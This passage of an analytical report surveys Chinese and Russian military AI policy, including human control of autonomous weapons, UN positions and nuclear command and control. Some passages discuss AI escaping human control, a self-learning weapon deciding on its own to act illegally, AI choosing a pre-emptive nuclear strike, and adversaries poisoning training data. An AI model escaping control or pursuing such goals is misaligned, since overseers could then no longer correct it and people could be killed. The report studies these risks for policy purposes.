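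Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense, replied that giving algorithms power over life and death could lead to "technological runaway", and that the disaster in the film *The Terminator* could become real. The ministry published his answer in Chinese and English, with the Chinese headline *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. "Runaway" is the ministry's translation of *shikong* (失控), the ordinary Chinese term for loss of control, which also appears in the headline.

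In Chinese, Jiang says that people should lead military applications of AI. The English version changes "should" to "must" and adds that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The translators probably took the addition from China's established diplomatic wording, which included almost the same phrase in 2021 and 2025. But foreign readers received a firmer commitment than Chinese readers did, and China Daily (2026) put it in the first sentence of its report.

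A film about machines fighting humanity suggests misalignment, but Jiang did not explain how a military system would come to fight humans. He blamed unrestricted American use of AI and did not discuss faults that Chinese systems might share. He also objected only to AI that influences decisions about war "excessively", which leaves room for the decision-support software that the PLA has been trying to buy. His statement shows that the ministry is willing to warn publicly about loss of control, especially when it can blame a rival, but it is weak evidence that the PLA applies the warning to itself.

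Defence Minister Dong Jun urged countries to strengthen control over AI at a defence forum in Beijing in September 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Министр обороны Китая призвал страны усилить контроль над ИИ* (2026). The article linked his appeal to AI's role in sharpening rivalry with the United States. "Control over AI" here may mean agreements between governments rather than an operator's ability to stop a weapon.

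Two days earlier, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic researchers raised when they warned that powerful models could escape human control. These preparations make it harder to dismiss all official Chinese concern as propaganda against Washington. But rules for civilian AI may not apply to the PLA, which is exempt from China's general data regulations.

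### The PLA's own dictionary

The PLA's official dictionary of military terms defined an "AI weapon" in 2011, seven years before the Geneva paper. In Kania's translation, this is a weapon that uses AI "to pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically". According to the entry, such weapons often combine systems for collecting information, storing knowledge, assisting decisions and carrying out missions. The definition does not require human control, a way to stop the weapon or any limit on learning.

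The dictionary and the Geneva paper describe almost opposite weapons. An AI weapon as the dictionary defines it can distinguish enemy targets, so one that worked properly would not meet the Geneva paper's criterion of indiscriminate effect. China could therefore ban every weapon that meets its Geneva definition and still build any that fits the dictionary's. The dictionary's definition is also closer than the Geneva paper's to the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

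The dictionary entry defines a term and doesn't set policy, so it shouldn't be read as permission to build uncontrolled weapons. It also predates most modern AI, and Kania expects the PLA's thinking to have developed since. The difference in vocabulary between China's military scientists and its diplomats is more revealing. The scientists write about "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" more often than "autonomous weapons", the term the diplomats use. An engineer working on an intelligentized missile might therefore not think that the Geneva principles applied to it.

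A senior missile designer at a Chinese state company predicted that commanders would be able to control future cruise missiles in real time, give them new tasks in flight, or "fire and forget". The first two options keep a person involved, but the third could produce a missile that nobody can suspend. That missile would still be outside the banned class if it attacked only the intended type of target.

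### Is there a rule behind the principles?

Kania found in 2020 that the PLA had no known equivalent of Directive 3000.09. It had published nothing about how it tested autonomous weapons, and the Central Military Commission had not released a policy or strategy for military AI. In its detailed papers of 2021, 2022 and April 2025, China asks countries to train operators, assess risks and regulate weapons by category, but it cites no Chinese military regulation that requires these measures.

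China may well have a secret rule, since the PLA keeps its joint operations guidelines secret and China reportedly forbids AI from leading its armed forces. Kania expected the PLA to keep people in or on the loop in the near term, partly because the technology was unreliable. She found no clear evidence that the PLA was more willing than other militaries to remove them.

Engineers may also build in safeguards without a published order requiring them. The designer of the GJ-1, an armed drone used by the Chinese air force, says it can land by itself when it meets unexpected conditions. This would be a sensible response to a lost link, but his description of one aircraft does not show that others are required to do the same.

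To put "suspended at any time" into practice, the PLA would have to tell engineers what a weapon must do when the stop command cannot reach it, for example whether it must return, land or destroy itself, or may continue for a limited time. Someone would have to test that behaviour under jamming and have the authority to reject a weapon that failed. China has not published any military rule that settles these questions or names the officials responsible.

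## Russian defence ministry policy and military debate on AI

Russia's highest-level military text, the Military Doctrine of December 2014, does not mention artificial intelligence. It lists drones, autonomous marine vehicles and robotic weapons among the features of modern war, but does not discuss what happens if one of them goes wrong. The closest it comes to addressing loss of control is a concern about outside interference, as it counts attempts to obstruct Russia's state and military command systems among the main military threats. The Russia Strategic Initiative reprints the doctrine in Russian and English.

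President Putin has not published a replacement for the Military Doctrine. Vesti.az's *Постпред РФ: военная доктрина допускает ядерную защиту союзников по ОДКБ* (2026) reports that Viktor Vasilyev, Russia's envoy to a military alliance of former Soviet states, was still citing it as current policy in August 2026. RIA Novosti's *В Совбезе рассказали о подготовке новой редакции стратегии безопасности* (2026), citing the Security Council, reports that a new edition of the national security strategy, a separate and broader document, is due in 2027. A new doctrine would have to fit that strategy, so it may well come even later.

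Russia's plans for buying weapons include AI. In August 2024, officials unveiled a ten-year defence plan with a separate section on AI, according to Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024). The Kremlin has since announced that the armaments programme for 2027–2036 will use AI widely. TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* lists the programme's priorities, which include air defence, communications, electronic warfare and unmanned systems.

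### The concept of July 2022

The defence ministry adopted its main public policy on military AI on 26 July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The policy, called a concept, covers how the armed forces develop and use weapons that contain AI. Russia made it public at the United Nations in March 2023, according to Samuel Bendett's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), a study for the Washington research institute CNAS.

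In *Russian military debates AI development and use*, Bendett (2023) called the concept the ministry's only official public document on AI across the armed forces and said it enshrines human control over many aspects of military AI. The concept's first public audience was foreign diplomats, and Russia had good reason to appear careful to them. Bendett considers a classified ministry programme, launched in 2014, the main guide for developing military robots.

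A 2025 Russian submission to the UN mentions the defence ministry's concept in a passage on obeying the law of war but does not set out its provisions. The rest of the submission is the best public guide to the ministry's principles, though diplomats may have softened them. Under these principles, the official who assigns an AI weapon's mission and orders its use is responsible for that use and must understand how the weapon works. Developers should assess risks throughout design, testing and deployment, and protect the weapon against unauthorized access. Armed forces should give priority to using AI to gather and process information for commanders.

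The ministry also opened an AI department in September 2022. Bendett describes its job as coordinating research and purchases, and does not mention any power to reject unsafe weapons. Russia has published nothing comparable to the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons.

### What Russia counts as human control

Russia explained its idea of human control in three UN papers, in 2024, 2025 and 2026. In the 2024 paper, it wrote that the control system of an autonomous weapon should allow "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to intervene by changing how the weapon operates or by deactivating it partly or completely. The 2025 paper repeats this almost word for word.

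An upper-level control system could be a headquarters staffed by officers or a piece of software. If one computer directed ten drones and could switch any of them off, the drones would meet the Russian condition even if nobody was watching. This would help if one drone's camera failed, but not if the computer itself had mistaken a column of ambulances for an enemy convoy, because the system responsible for stopping the attack would have ordered it.

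The 2024 and 2025 papers also give eight ways to exercise control:

- making the system more reliable and tolerant of faults;
- limiting the types of target;
- limiting the duration, area and scale of use;
- intervening in time and deactivating the system;
- testing it in real operating conditions;
- allowing only trained people to operate it;
- controlling production;
- controlling disposal.

Only the fourth requires that someone be able to stop the weapon once it is in use. The others are sensible precautions, and the Pentagon also relies on limits of time and area when a drone is beyond radio contact. But Russia insists that each state may choose its own forms of control, which need not be direct. A government could therefore build a reliable drone, train its crew, restrict it to one valley for an hour, and describe it as under human control even if nobody could recall it.

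In its latest paper, from June 2026, the Russian Federation (2026) listed deactivation only among "possible methods" of control. It left out the sentence about what a control system should allow, as well as an earlier recommendation that operators continuously monitor a weapon and be able to end its mission in an emergency. Russia may not have meant to withdraw either point, since the 2026 paper refers readers to the 2025 submission for its basic approach.

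Russia refuses to discuss a growing list of concepts. In 2024 it rejected "meaningful human control" and the "form and degree of human involvement" as political terms with no general relation to law. In 2025 it added predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The objection to reliability is odd, because Russia lists reliability first among its own control methods. It may accept reliability as an engineering goal and oppose it only as an international standard that foreigners could use to judge Russian weapons.

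Russia also argued in its 2025 submission that AI weapons can be safer than human operators because they can reduce the harm that results from an operator's errors, mental or physical state, and "moral, religious, ethical attitudes". Tired or frightened soldiers do make terrible mistakes, but an operator's moral attitudes may also stop him from firing at people who are trying to surrender. The US Air Force, by contrast, worries about losing "human firewalls" of this kind.

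### Is existing law enough?

Russia's legal position has barely changed since the Geneva talks began. The Russian Federation (2018) wanted to discuss only future weapons with an "advanced" level of AI, which would have kept existing automated systems out of the talks. In 2021 it considered the existing rules "sufficient" and saw no need to modernize or adapt them. Its 2024 definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system covers only fully autonomous systems that work without any operator involvement and are not "ordnance". A loitering munition such as Russia's Lancet could count as ordnance and so fall outside the definition, even if it chose its own target.

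There are reasonable arguments for Russia's position that existing law is adequate. The law of war already forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon. It binds people, so a commander cannot escape responsibility by blaming software. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons before they adopt them. Russia also asks who would decide whether a country's use of AI was "responsible", and suspects that leading countries would write standards to suit themselves. Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026) points out that the United States also treats existing law as adequate.

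As Russia stresses, Article 36 does not prescribe how a state should review a weapon or oblige it to publish the result. Outsiders therefore cannot verify whether Russian reviewers tested a drone's stop command under jamming, or whether they would have rejected a drone that failed the test. Existing law also covers only some kinds of loss of control. For example, an air-defence battery that fired on a stray reconnaissance plane could comply with every rule on choosing targets and still start a war.

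Mako's main objection is based on battlefield evidence. Since mid-2025 Russian forces have flown small attack drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, so the operator can see through the camera and call off the attack despite jamming. Russia recommends this kind of timely intervention in its UN papers. Yet investigators have documented Russian crews deliberately hunting civilians with such drones. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in Ukraine in 2025, a 120 percent increase in total casualties over 2024.

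This is strong evidence against trusting a government to police itself, and against the claim that better technology alone will protect civilians. It is weak evidence about loss of control, because the operators Mako describes had control and used it to commit crimes. A requirement for meaningful human control would not have stopped them unless someone also enforced the law.

A stronger challenge to Russia's legal argument came from Colonel of Justice E. A. Glukhov, a Russian military lawyer. He wrote in *Military Thought*, the defence ministry's journal, in 2022 that Russia had no special rules for military AI and that this gap could have critical consequences. He points out that neither international nor Russian law requires a person to take part when a robot kills, according to the translation in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), a collection from the US research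 organization CNA. He also sees a problem in criminal law, because Russia's constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were not offences when they committed them, and nobody can break a rule on AI weapons if none exists.

Glukhov wanted legislators to decide which weapons must never have AI, which decisions only a person may make, and when a machine must stop, for example if an enemy raises a white flag. He would consider letting AI act alone against a missile heading for a command post, but wanted separate rules for attack. He also wanted to protect operators who disagree with the software. Without that protection, he warned, a soldier becomes an armed "Pavlov's dog" who presses whatever button AI recommends.

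Glukhov's article appeared at about the time the ministry adopted its concept, so the ministry may already have been preparing some of the rules he wanted. In 2025 Russia told the UN that its legislation fully covered the guiding principles on autonomous weapons that states agreed on in Geneva in 2019. But those principles are general, and a country could satisfy them without answering most of Glukhov's questions.

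### Humans in the loop, for now

Russian officials regularly promise to keep people in charge. Bendett reports that the ministry's guiding approach is to keep a human in the loop, and that its officials say the commander always makes the final decision. They present AI as a way to collect and sort data faster.

Many military writers expect this to be temporary. Bendett finds that, in the long term, they foresee machines replacing people in combat while humans monitor the battlefield and check the robots' decisions. In 2020 the deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, a Russian agency that funds experimental military technology, predicted that robots would eventually replace human fighters because they would act faster and more accurately.

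The reasons for keeping people in command are often practical. Some ministry researchers argue that neural networks learn from expert knowledge and official manuals, so the software will not find the ingenious or risky solution that a commander under pressure might. They believe a lifetime of experience "does not fit into any computer program in principle".

Vasily Burenok, a retired major general and probably the best-known Russian theorist of military AI, had made a related argument in *Military Thought* in April 2021. He leads the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences and once headed the defence ministry institute that studies future weapons. According to *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021), Burenok thought that writing algorithms for a weapon was easier than automating command, because situations in war do not repeat themselves. In his view,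 automation could so far only prepare information for a commander's decision.

These arguments would be much weaker if AI became good at handling unfamiliar situations, as Burenok wanted. A moral objection would last longer. In *Искусственный интеллект: сущность, принципы работы, области применения*, Buravlev and Vetoshkin (2024) argue that AI cannot replace human intelligence because human intelligence has a spiritual, moral and ethical side. Glukhov likewise thought that only a person could show mercy and bear legal responsibility.

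The army's own habits have also slowed the adoption of AI. Riddle's *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army* attributes this to the political leadership's distrust of the armed forces, distrust within the ranks, automation tools that don't work well together, and a dependence on paperwork. Chinese leaders may see AI as a way around officers they do not trust, but in Russia distrust appears to hinder adoption, perhaps because commanders must share information before a common system can use it.

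### Enemy interference and the case for autonomy

Russian officers worry a great deal about what an enemy could do to their systems. In another *Military Thought* article translated by CNA, Lieutenant General A. V. Sergeantov and two other officers write of high-tech command networks that "the more complex the system, the more vulnerable elements in it." They are describing how to defeat a technologically advanced state, but the same reasoning applies to any network Russia builds. As an example of deception, Glukhov describes an enemy using AI to clone a commander's voice and radio orders to the commander's soldiers.

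Russian fears about AI also include distrust of foreign technology. Bendett describes a leadership that feels constantly attacked by Western attempts to "hack" into Russia's military, economy and society, and that wants "technological sovereignty", or less dependence on imported systems. In his accounts, the main complaint is less that foreigners have hidden something in the software than that they can cut off supplies, as they did with sanctions after 2022. The Pentagon had the same worry about Anthropic cutting off supply. CNAS expects Russia to rely on China for AI technology, which would still leave it dependent on a foreign supplier.

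Electronic attack is the most immediate danger to drones. A third *Military Thought* article in CNA's collection, on defence against drones, identifies their radio links and satellite navigation as weak points. It recommends jamming these first and shooting down any drones that get through. It lists receivers for GLONASS, Russia's own navigation system, among those open to interference, so Russian drones are vulnerable too.

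Autonomous weapons can operate without a communications link to a human operator. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) studied Russian military and foreign policy journals from January 2014 to October 2024. Some writers in these journals expected the most advanced robots to be fully autonomous, able to choose and attack targets in groups, and "resistant to manipulation". Some warned of ethical risks, and many thought such robots were 10 to 15 years away.

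Autonomy protects a drone from jamming and enemy takeover, but it also shuts out the drone's own operator. If the software mistakes a tractor for a tank once the link is gone, nobody can correct it. Removing the link to prevent an enemy takeover therefore makes a force more vulnerable to technical failure. Decoys can also still fool the drone's camera, just as they can fool a person. Russia's UN papers allow this trade-off because they count limits on targets, time and area as control, even when no operator can intervene.

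Controlling a drone through a fibre-optic cable is another way to resist jamming. The cable keeps the operator in control but limits the drone's range and movement. The spread of these drones in Ukraine shows that jamming does not always force an army to choose autonomy, though a cable is little use to a drone that has to fly hundreds of kilometres.

### What the war in Ukraine changed

Bendett divides Russian work on military AI into the periods before and after the February 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Before it, new projects multiplied and opinions about AI's role varied. Afterwards, sanctions cut off equipment and many programmers left the country. The ministry had already admitted that it lacked technical skills and that decision-makers were not ready to introduce AI. Both problems make technical failure more likely, because an army short of engineers will find it harder to test what it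 buys.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine, its military theorists gave growing weight to psychological pressure, information superiority and wars won with little fighting, according to Puranen and Kukkola. The invasion turned attention back to large conventional battles, and in 2025 one Russian author called the conflict a "watershed war" that went against earlier theory. Many of the military scholars Puranen and Kukkola read see the war as a demonstration of what AI can do for drones, air defence, electronic warfare and command.

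In 2025 Russia formed the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones, which gives officers who want more capable drones an organization of their own. Interest in AI has also spread to internal security. In November 2025 the journal of the National Guard, which polices protests and guards important sites, published *Перспективы применения робототехнических комплексов (систем) с искусственным интеллектом* (2025), an article on how the Guard's own troops might use robots with AI.

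The autonomy of Russia's existing weapons is harder to establish. In May 2024, CNAS could not tell whether the ministry had used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine, and warned that Russian claims often exceed capabilities. By April 2026, Mako was describing machine vision that helped drones navigate and recognize targets despite interference, but he thought a human commander still made the final decision to attack.

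CNAS also warned that Russia might accept more risk in how it used AI if it felt it was falling behind. Puranen and Kukkola found the same pressure in the journals, where Russian scholars acknowledge the dangers of an AI arms race but consider military AI essential because lagging behind would threaten the country's security and sovereignty. Technical lag gives a military a reason to field a weapon before testing is finished. Defence Secretary Hegseth used much the same argument about speed in the Pentagon's AI strategy.

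Public debate has become harder to follow since the invasion of Ukraine because Russia now releases less information about its military technology. Bendett noticed in 2023 that Russian military academics wrote little in public about generative AI, and suspected that they discussed it in classified settings. Any officer's report of a drone attacking its own side after losing its link is also unlikely to appear in a journal.

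Civilian academics still write about wider consequences. Kovalev's *Внедрение автономных цифровых платформ в военной сфере* (2025) examines how autonomous platforms change military institutions. Vadim Kozyulin of the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy lectured in April 2026 on military AI as a threat to international security. His slides, *Военный искусственный интеллект* (2026), begin with earlier technologies that pushed armies towards particular strategies, such as the railways and mobilization timetables behind Germany's Schlieffen Plan. This is a good comparison for machine-speed escalation because governments in 1914 found it hard to halt mobilization once it had begun.

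### Do Russian writers fear misalignment?

Russian military writers discuss interference and technical lag much more than systems that pursue the wrong goal. Puranen and Kukkola summarise the debate on AI as seven core assumptions about command, robots, cheap ways to offset a stronger rival, information superiority, military power, deterrence and sovereignty. None of these assumptions is that people might lose control of a working system. Even the passages on deterrence are mostly about what an enemy's AI could do to Russia, such as helping the enemy destroy Russian forces in a first strike.

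That pattern is only suggestive, because Puranen and Kukkola did not count how often authors raised each danger. They were looking for ideas about how AI changes warfare, so their summary could easily have omitted a warning made in an article's last paragraph.

Burenok's 2021 article warns that letting any system, however perfect, plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms is "a very risky path", with consequences that nobody yet fully understands. He sees a risk to "all of humanity" as well as to the designer, and it doesn't depend on enemy action or a malfunction. He also defines AI by its ability to learn and to rewrite its own software, so the danger he describes comes from a capability he considers essential to AI. He complains that Russians apply the term to simple automation.

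Glukhov goes further, arguing that a self-learning program will eventually differ from the one its developer delivered, even if nobody alters it. In his view, the developer cannot answer for what the program has become, and the operator cannot fully control a system with "rules of behavior unknown to him". He thinks such a system could decide by itself to do something illegal. His account of how people might lose control of a working weapon is clearer than anything in the Pentagon's directive. But he is mainly interested in who would be liable, and he doesn't suggest that AI might hide its aims or resist being switched off.

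Glukhov's and Burenok's views are not fully independent, since Glukhov cites Burenok on what distinguishes AI from automation. Neither man could bind the armed forces, and both wanted Russia to have the technology. Glukhov concludes that the state that wins the race for AI will gain a critical military advantage, provided it stays within the law. Their articles show that some Russian officers think about misalignment, though officers may still think about it less than about jamming.

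These texts also rarely discuss machine-speed escalation. The 2026 UN paper treats speed as one of AI's main advantages. It describes the benefits of military AI over several paragraphs but refers to many of the risks only by their paragraph numbers in a UN report. In July 2023, diplomats from the Permanent Mission of the Russian Federation to the United Nations read out an AI system's answer to a question about itself, including a warning that autonomous weapons could have "unpredictable consequences and exacerbate armed conflicts". Because the AI system produced the warning, it is poor evidence of what Russian officials believe.

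A division of labour may partly explain this. In a survey of Russian writing on AI and nuclear weapons, the European Leadership Network found that military authors mostly discuss technical matters, that international relations scholars discuss stability and arms control, and that the two groups only occasionally overlap. An engineer who reads only the military authors would learn how to protect a drone's data link, but much less about how an opponent's automated defences might respond to the drone.

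Russia's 2025 submission calls for tests at every stage of a weapon's life, including while it is in service, which could help against the danger Burenok described. If a system rewrites its own software, repeated tests might reveal that it has changed since engineers approved it. Russia has not published how often these tests must take place, what result would require a weapon to be withdrawn, or who would order the withdrawal.

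## Human control over nuclear launch

The United States and China have publicly agreed on one limit to military AI, that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no equivalent public pledge. This limit is meant to prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war by itself. It does much less to prevent a likelier danger, that a person orders a launch because software has given them false information.

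The decision to launch comes late in a process called nuclear command, control and communications. Satellites and radars scan for missiles, computers combine the data, and officers judge whether an attack is under way. Planners propose targets, a leader decides whether to launch, and secure links carry the order to the crews. AI could enter at any of these steps, so the value of a pledge of human control depends on how many of them it covers.

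### What the United States has promised

The United States made its broadest promise in the Nuclear Posture Review, which the Pentagon published in October 2022. It committed to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. The words "informing" and "executing" extend the promise to steps before the decision, such as assessing a warning, and to steps after the order. France, Britain and the United States used very similar words in a joint statement that Yuan quotes. A posture review is official policy, but a new administration can replace it.

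Two texts from late 2024 strengthened the promise. The framework accompanying President Biden's AI memorandum, NSM-25, forbade agencies from using AI to remove the human from those actions. In December, Congress passed a defence authorization act that made it US policy for AI not to compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The act's statement of policy is weaker than the framework's prohibition, but a president cannot repeal the act alone.

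The explicit ban seems to have lapsed when President Trump replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11 in June 2026, unless the new memorandum's classified annex repeats it. The lapse is poor evidence that the administration wants to automate nuclear launch, since the 2024 law is still in force and NSPM-11 keeps human commanders accountable. But officials who want to know exactly what the policy requires now have to rely on older texts.

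According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would make the principle law by banning the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to also ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets.

### The sentence from Biden and Xi

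According to the White House's account, which Yuan quotes, Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met on 16 November 2024. They also stressed that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it prudently.

The sentence comes from a summary of a meeting, so it has political weight but no legal force. Neither government has to define "human control", show how it applies the principle or admit inspectors. Affirming a need is also slightly weaker than promising to meet it. Even so, the sentence was a step forward for China, whose 2021 paper on military AI called for human control of "relevant weapon systems" without explicitly mentioning nuclear ones, as Su and Yuan (2023) had pointed out in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*.

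The joint statement is narrower than the 2022 American policy because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the actions that inform or execute it. The two presidents may have wanted a statement they could agree on quickly, because a broader one would have raised questions about warning systems, which both countries keep secret.

### What Chinese specialists expect from AI

Su and Yuan's study for the European Leadership Network is an annotated bibliography with long translated extracts from Chinese articles. Yuan's May 2026 brief on the same subject reuses some of the study's sources and arguments, so the two works are not independent. Both are evidence of what Chinese specialists write, but Yuan found very little public information about how far China has put AI into its own nuclear forces.

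These specialists expect AI to help mainly by improving warning. Software could compare data from many sensors and identify a nuclear attack faster and more reliably than officers. It could also predict where an enemy might deploy its weapons. Some want AI to protect command networks from hacking and jamming, for example by rerouting messages automatically when an attack destroys part of the network. Others expect it to help missiles navigate more accurately and resist deception.

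One article in the bibliography describes autonomous nuclear launchers as technically achievable but lists reliability, legal and moral opinion, and the military's lack of trust as obstacles. Reliability and military trust could improve as the technology advances.

The most common position in the bibliography is more cautious. Su and Yuan found what seems to be a general consensus among policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should only assist strategic command, and that humans should keep the final decision even if AI advances quickly. This view was unofficial in 2023, but Biden and Xi's statement a year later closely matched it.

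### False warnings

Several Chinese authors fear that the same software would produce false warnings that people could not stop in time. One article argues that intelligent early warning makes it hard to intervene when an alarm is false, which increases the risk of misjudgement. Another extends the common concern about unexplainable AI to nuclear security, which depends on trust.

An adversary could also cause the error. The bibliography includes a warning that opponents or third parties may "contaminate" training data so that the system misclassifies its inputs. Engineers would struggle to discover the problem because they have to test a nuclear warning system with simulations instead of a real attack, and an adversary could corrupt the data in a way that simulations do not reveal. This is seizure by an adversary, although it would look like a technical failure.

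One Chinese article hints at misalignment, warning that AI may choose a pre-emptive nuclear strike if it sees a chance of eventual superiority. The article does not describe how a system would acquire such a goal, and it may only mean that the system would calculate badly. Wargame experiments with language models give the concern some support.

As elsewhere in Chinese military writing, some of these arguments come from abroad. For instance, two PLA analysts' list of the benefits of AI for nuclear forces follows a 2019 article by the scholar James Johnson.

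### The fear of losing the deterrent

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons so that the opponent can't strike back. China has long relied on its ability to retaliate after such an attack, which it protects partly by hiding and moving its missiles. Yuan reports that Chinese analysts worry that American AI could find land-based launchers and submarines in surveillance data. The United States could then attack them with accurate conventional weapons as well as nuclear ones, and use better missile defences against missiles fired from any that survived.

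A first strike does not have to be certain to succeed for the fear of it to matter. According to one extract in the bibliography, AI needs only to weaken the credibility of retaliation. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and expects 60 to survive a first strike. If an opponent's new surveillance system leads the country's generals to expect only 10 to survive, they have a strong reason to fire as soon as they receive a warning, before the missiles land. They then have less time to check whether the warning is real, even if the opponent never intended to attack and its software works badly.

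Other Chinese authors think this danger is exaggerated. They argue that AI cannot fundamentally change the ability of the major powers' nuclear weapons to survive an attack or get past missile defences. Surveillance still suffers from limited data, and countries can harden, hide and duplicate their forces. Yuan finds general confidence that strategic stability will survive, and agreement that AI will affect conventional weapons more than nuclear ones.

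The sceptics have a good case as long as hidden nuclear forces stay hidden. But conventional weapons remain a worry because conventional and nuclear forces overlap. If a country uses the same radars and communications for both, an AI-guided strike on a conventional headquarters may look like the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Biden and Xi's sentence does not address this risk, since both countries could keep people in full control of nuclear decisions while AI-enabled conventional weapons made those people more desperate.

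### Russia's missile forces

Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, which operate its land-based long-range missiles, have been interested in AI for years. According to Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, the forces' encyclopedia defines military AI as research into systems that imitate human perception and logical inference. The forces' interests include missile guidance, support for commanders' decisions, and expert systems, which apply rules drawn from specialists' knowledge.

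The published projects Stefanovich cites are modest. In 2015, researchers proposed an automated supply system for mobile missile units, partly to keep communications stable under electronic attack. In 2018, others described a neural network for predicting the remaining life of missile components, which they tested on civilian air-conditioning equipment. Stefanovich also expects AI to help assess the scale and source of an attack, plan retaliation and move forces out of danger.

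He worries more about officers relying on a machine's conclusions than about a machine that fires by itself. People would still assess the situation, decide and use the weapons, but they "may rely solely on 'machine' data". He adds that an attack on the systems supplying this data would then have much graver consequences. His article dates from around the end of the 2010s, when AI could do far less, and the argument has become more important since.

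Stefanovich also says that AI would be very useful in Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, but very dangerous if the vehicle got out of control. A human might order its launch and have no reliable way to recall it. That order would be enough to satisfy a pledge limited to "the decision to use" a nuclear weapon.

*Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, the European Leadership Network's companion bibliography, includes an extract that reflects an older idea of warning. Radar equipment and command posts detected a missile launch, then personnel analysed the missile's parameters and made the final decision on whether the launch was valid. This division of labour works if the personnel can see those parameters and have time to study them.

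### Perimeter

Perimeter, often called Dead Hand in the West, is a Soviet-era system for ensuring that Russia can retaliate even if an attack kills its leaders. Its present condition is secret. Public accounts, largely from people who worked on Soviet weapons, describe its basic operation in this way:

1. In a crisis, the leadership activates the system.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Russian territory, and the system checks whether it can still communicate with the high command.
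3. If it detects explosions and cannot reach the high command, authority to launch passes to a small duty crew in a protected bunker.
4. If the crew orders retaliation, special rockets take off and transmit the launch order to the surviving nuclear forces.

On this account, the leaders decide whether to activate Perimeter, its machinery determines whether the conditions for passing authority to the crew have been met, and the crew decides whether to fire. Stefanovich likewise says that a human always remains in the chain, and he considers fully autonomous launch only a theoretical possibility. He prefers to describe Perimeter as an additional command circuit for the nuclear forces.

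One argument is that such a system makes war less likely. A president who is confident that retaliation will follow an attack can wait when a warning looks doubtful. Without that confidence, he might feel he had to launch before the missiles arrived. The argument depends on the sensors and the crew. Officers who have lost contact with Moscow and see readings indicating nuclear explosions have almost no independent way to find out what happened. They would formally control the decision, but nearly all their information would come from the system.

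Perimeter is much older than modern machine learning, and public accounts do not show that Russia has added any to it. But Stefanovich thinks fully automated retaliation is technically feasible, and that giving machines advance authority to launch "may well return to the agenda" if relations between the nuclear powers deteriorate quickly. This is one analyst's forecast, though it suggests that Russia's restraint depends partly on political conditions.

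Russia has had several chances to promise that people will keep this authority, but it appears in none of the statements that Yuan describes. The other four nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, China, France and Britain, have each joined at least one. Stefanovich is a researcher, so his assurance is not an official commitment. Russia's UN papers on human control concern autonomous weapons in general and let each state choose its own methods.

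### A launch order based on filtered data

Suppose two nuclear powers are in a severe crisis, and the chance that the first attacks the second in any given hour is 1 in 10,000. The second relies on AI software that detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 hour out of 1,000. The software then reports an attack.

The alarm is probably false, even though the software seems excellent. In a million such hours there would be 100 real attacks, and the software would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be real. A president who hears that the system is "99 percent accurate" may assume that an alarm means a 99 percent chance of attack.

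The usual protection against false alarms is a second source of warning. If a separate radar system is equally accurate and its errors are independent, both systems would detect an attack in about 98 of the real cases, and both would give a false alarm in about one quiet hour in the million. When both systems sound an alarm, the probability that the attack is real would be about 99 percent, compared with 9 percent for a single alarm.

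Now suppose both sensors feed the same fusion software. It misclassifies sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust, then classifies ambiguous radar returns as missiles because it has already counted the exhaust as evidence of an attack. The president hears that satellites and radar have both detected missiles. In the worst case, when the first error always produces the second, the chance of a real attack is still only 9 percent. The officers see only the combined result on their screens, and nobody can separate the original signals in the ten minutes before the president must decide.

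A planning tool now recommends striking the enemy's missile fields immediately and predicts that the country will lose most of its own missiles if it waits. The president asks whether the information is reliable, is told that two systems have confirmed it, and authorizes a launch. A human controlled the decision throughout, so both governments would have complied with Biden and Xi's statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

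The American policy of 2022 would cover more of this process, as the table shows.

| Step | US posture review, 2022 | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Senate draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing a warning | Covered if "critical to informing" the president | Not covered | Not covered |
| Proposing targets | Covered on the same condition | Not covered | Not covered |
| Deciding to launch | Covered | Covered | Covered |
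| Carrying out the order | Covered where critical | Not covered | Covers a decision to detonate |

Even the broadest wording might not have prevented the mistake, because an officer who reads the fused picture and passes it on counts as a human in the loop for an action that informs the president. To make the officer's role useful, the military would need to keep at least one warning channel separate from the shared software, let the officer see its signals directly, and teach leaders how often alarms are false. It would also need weapons that could survive an attack, so that the president could wait. None of the public pledges requires these measures.

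### The United Nations vote

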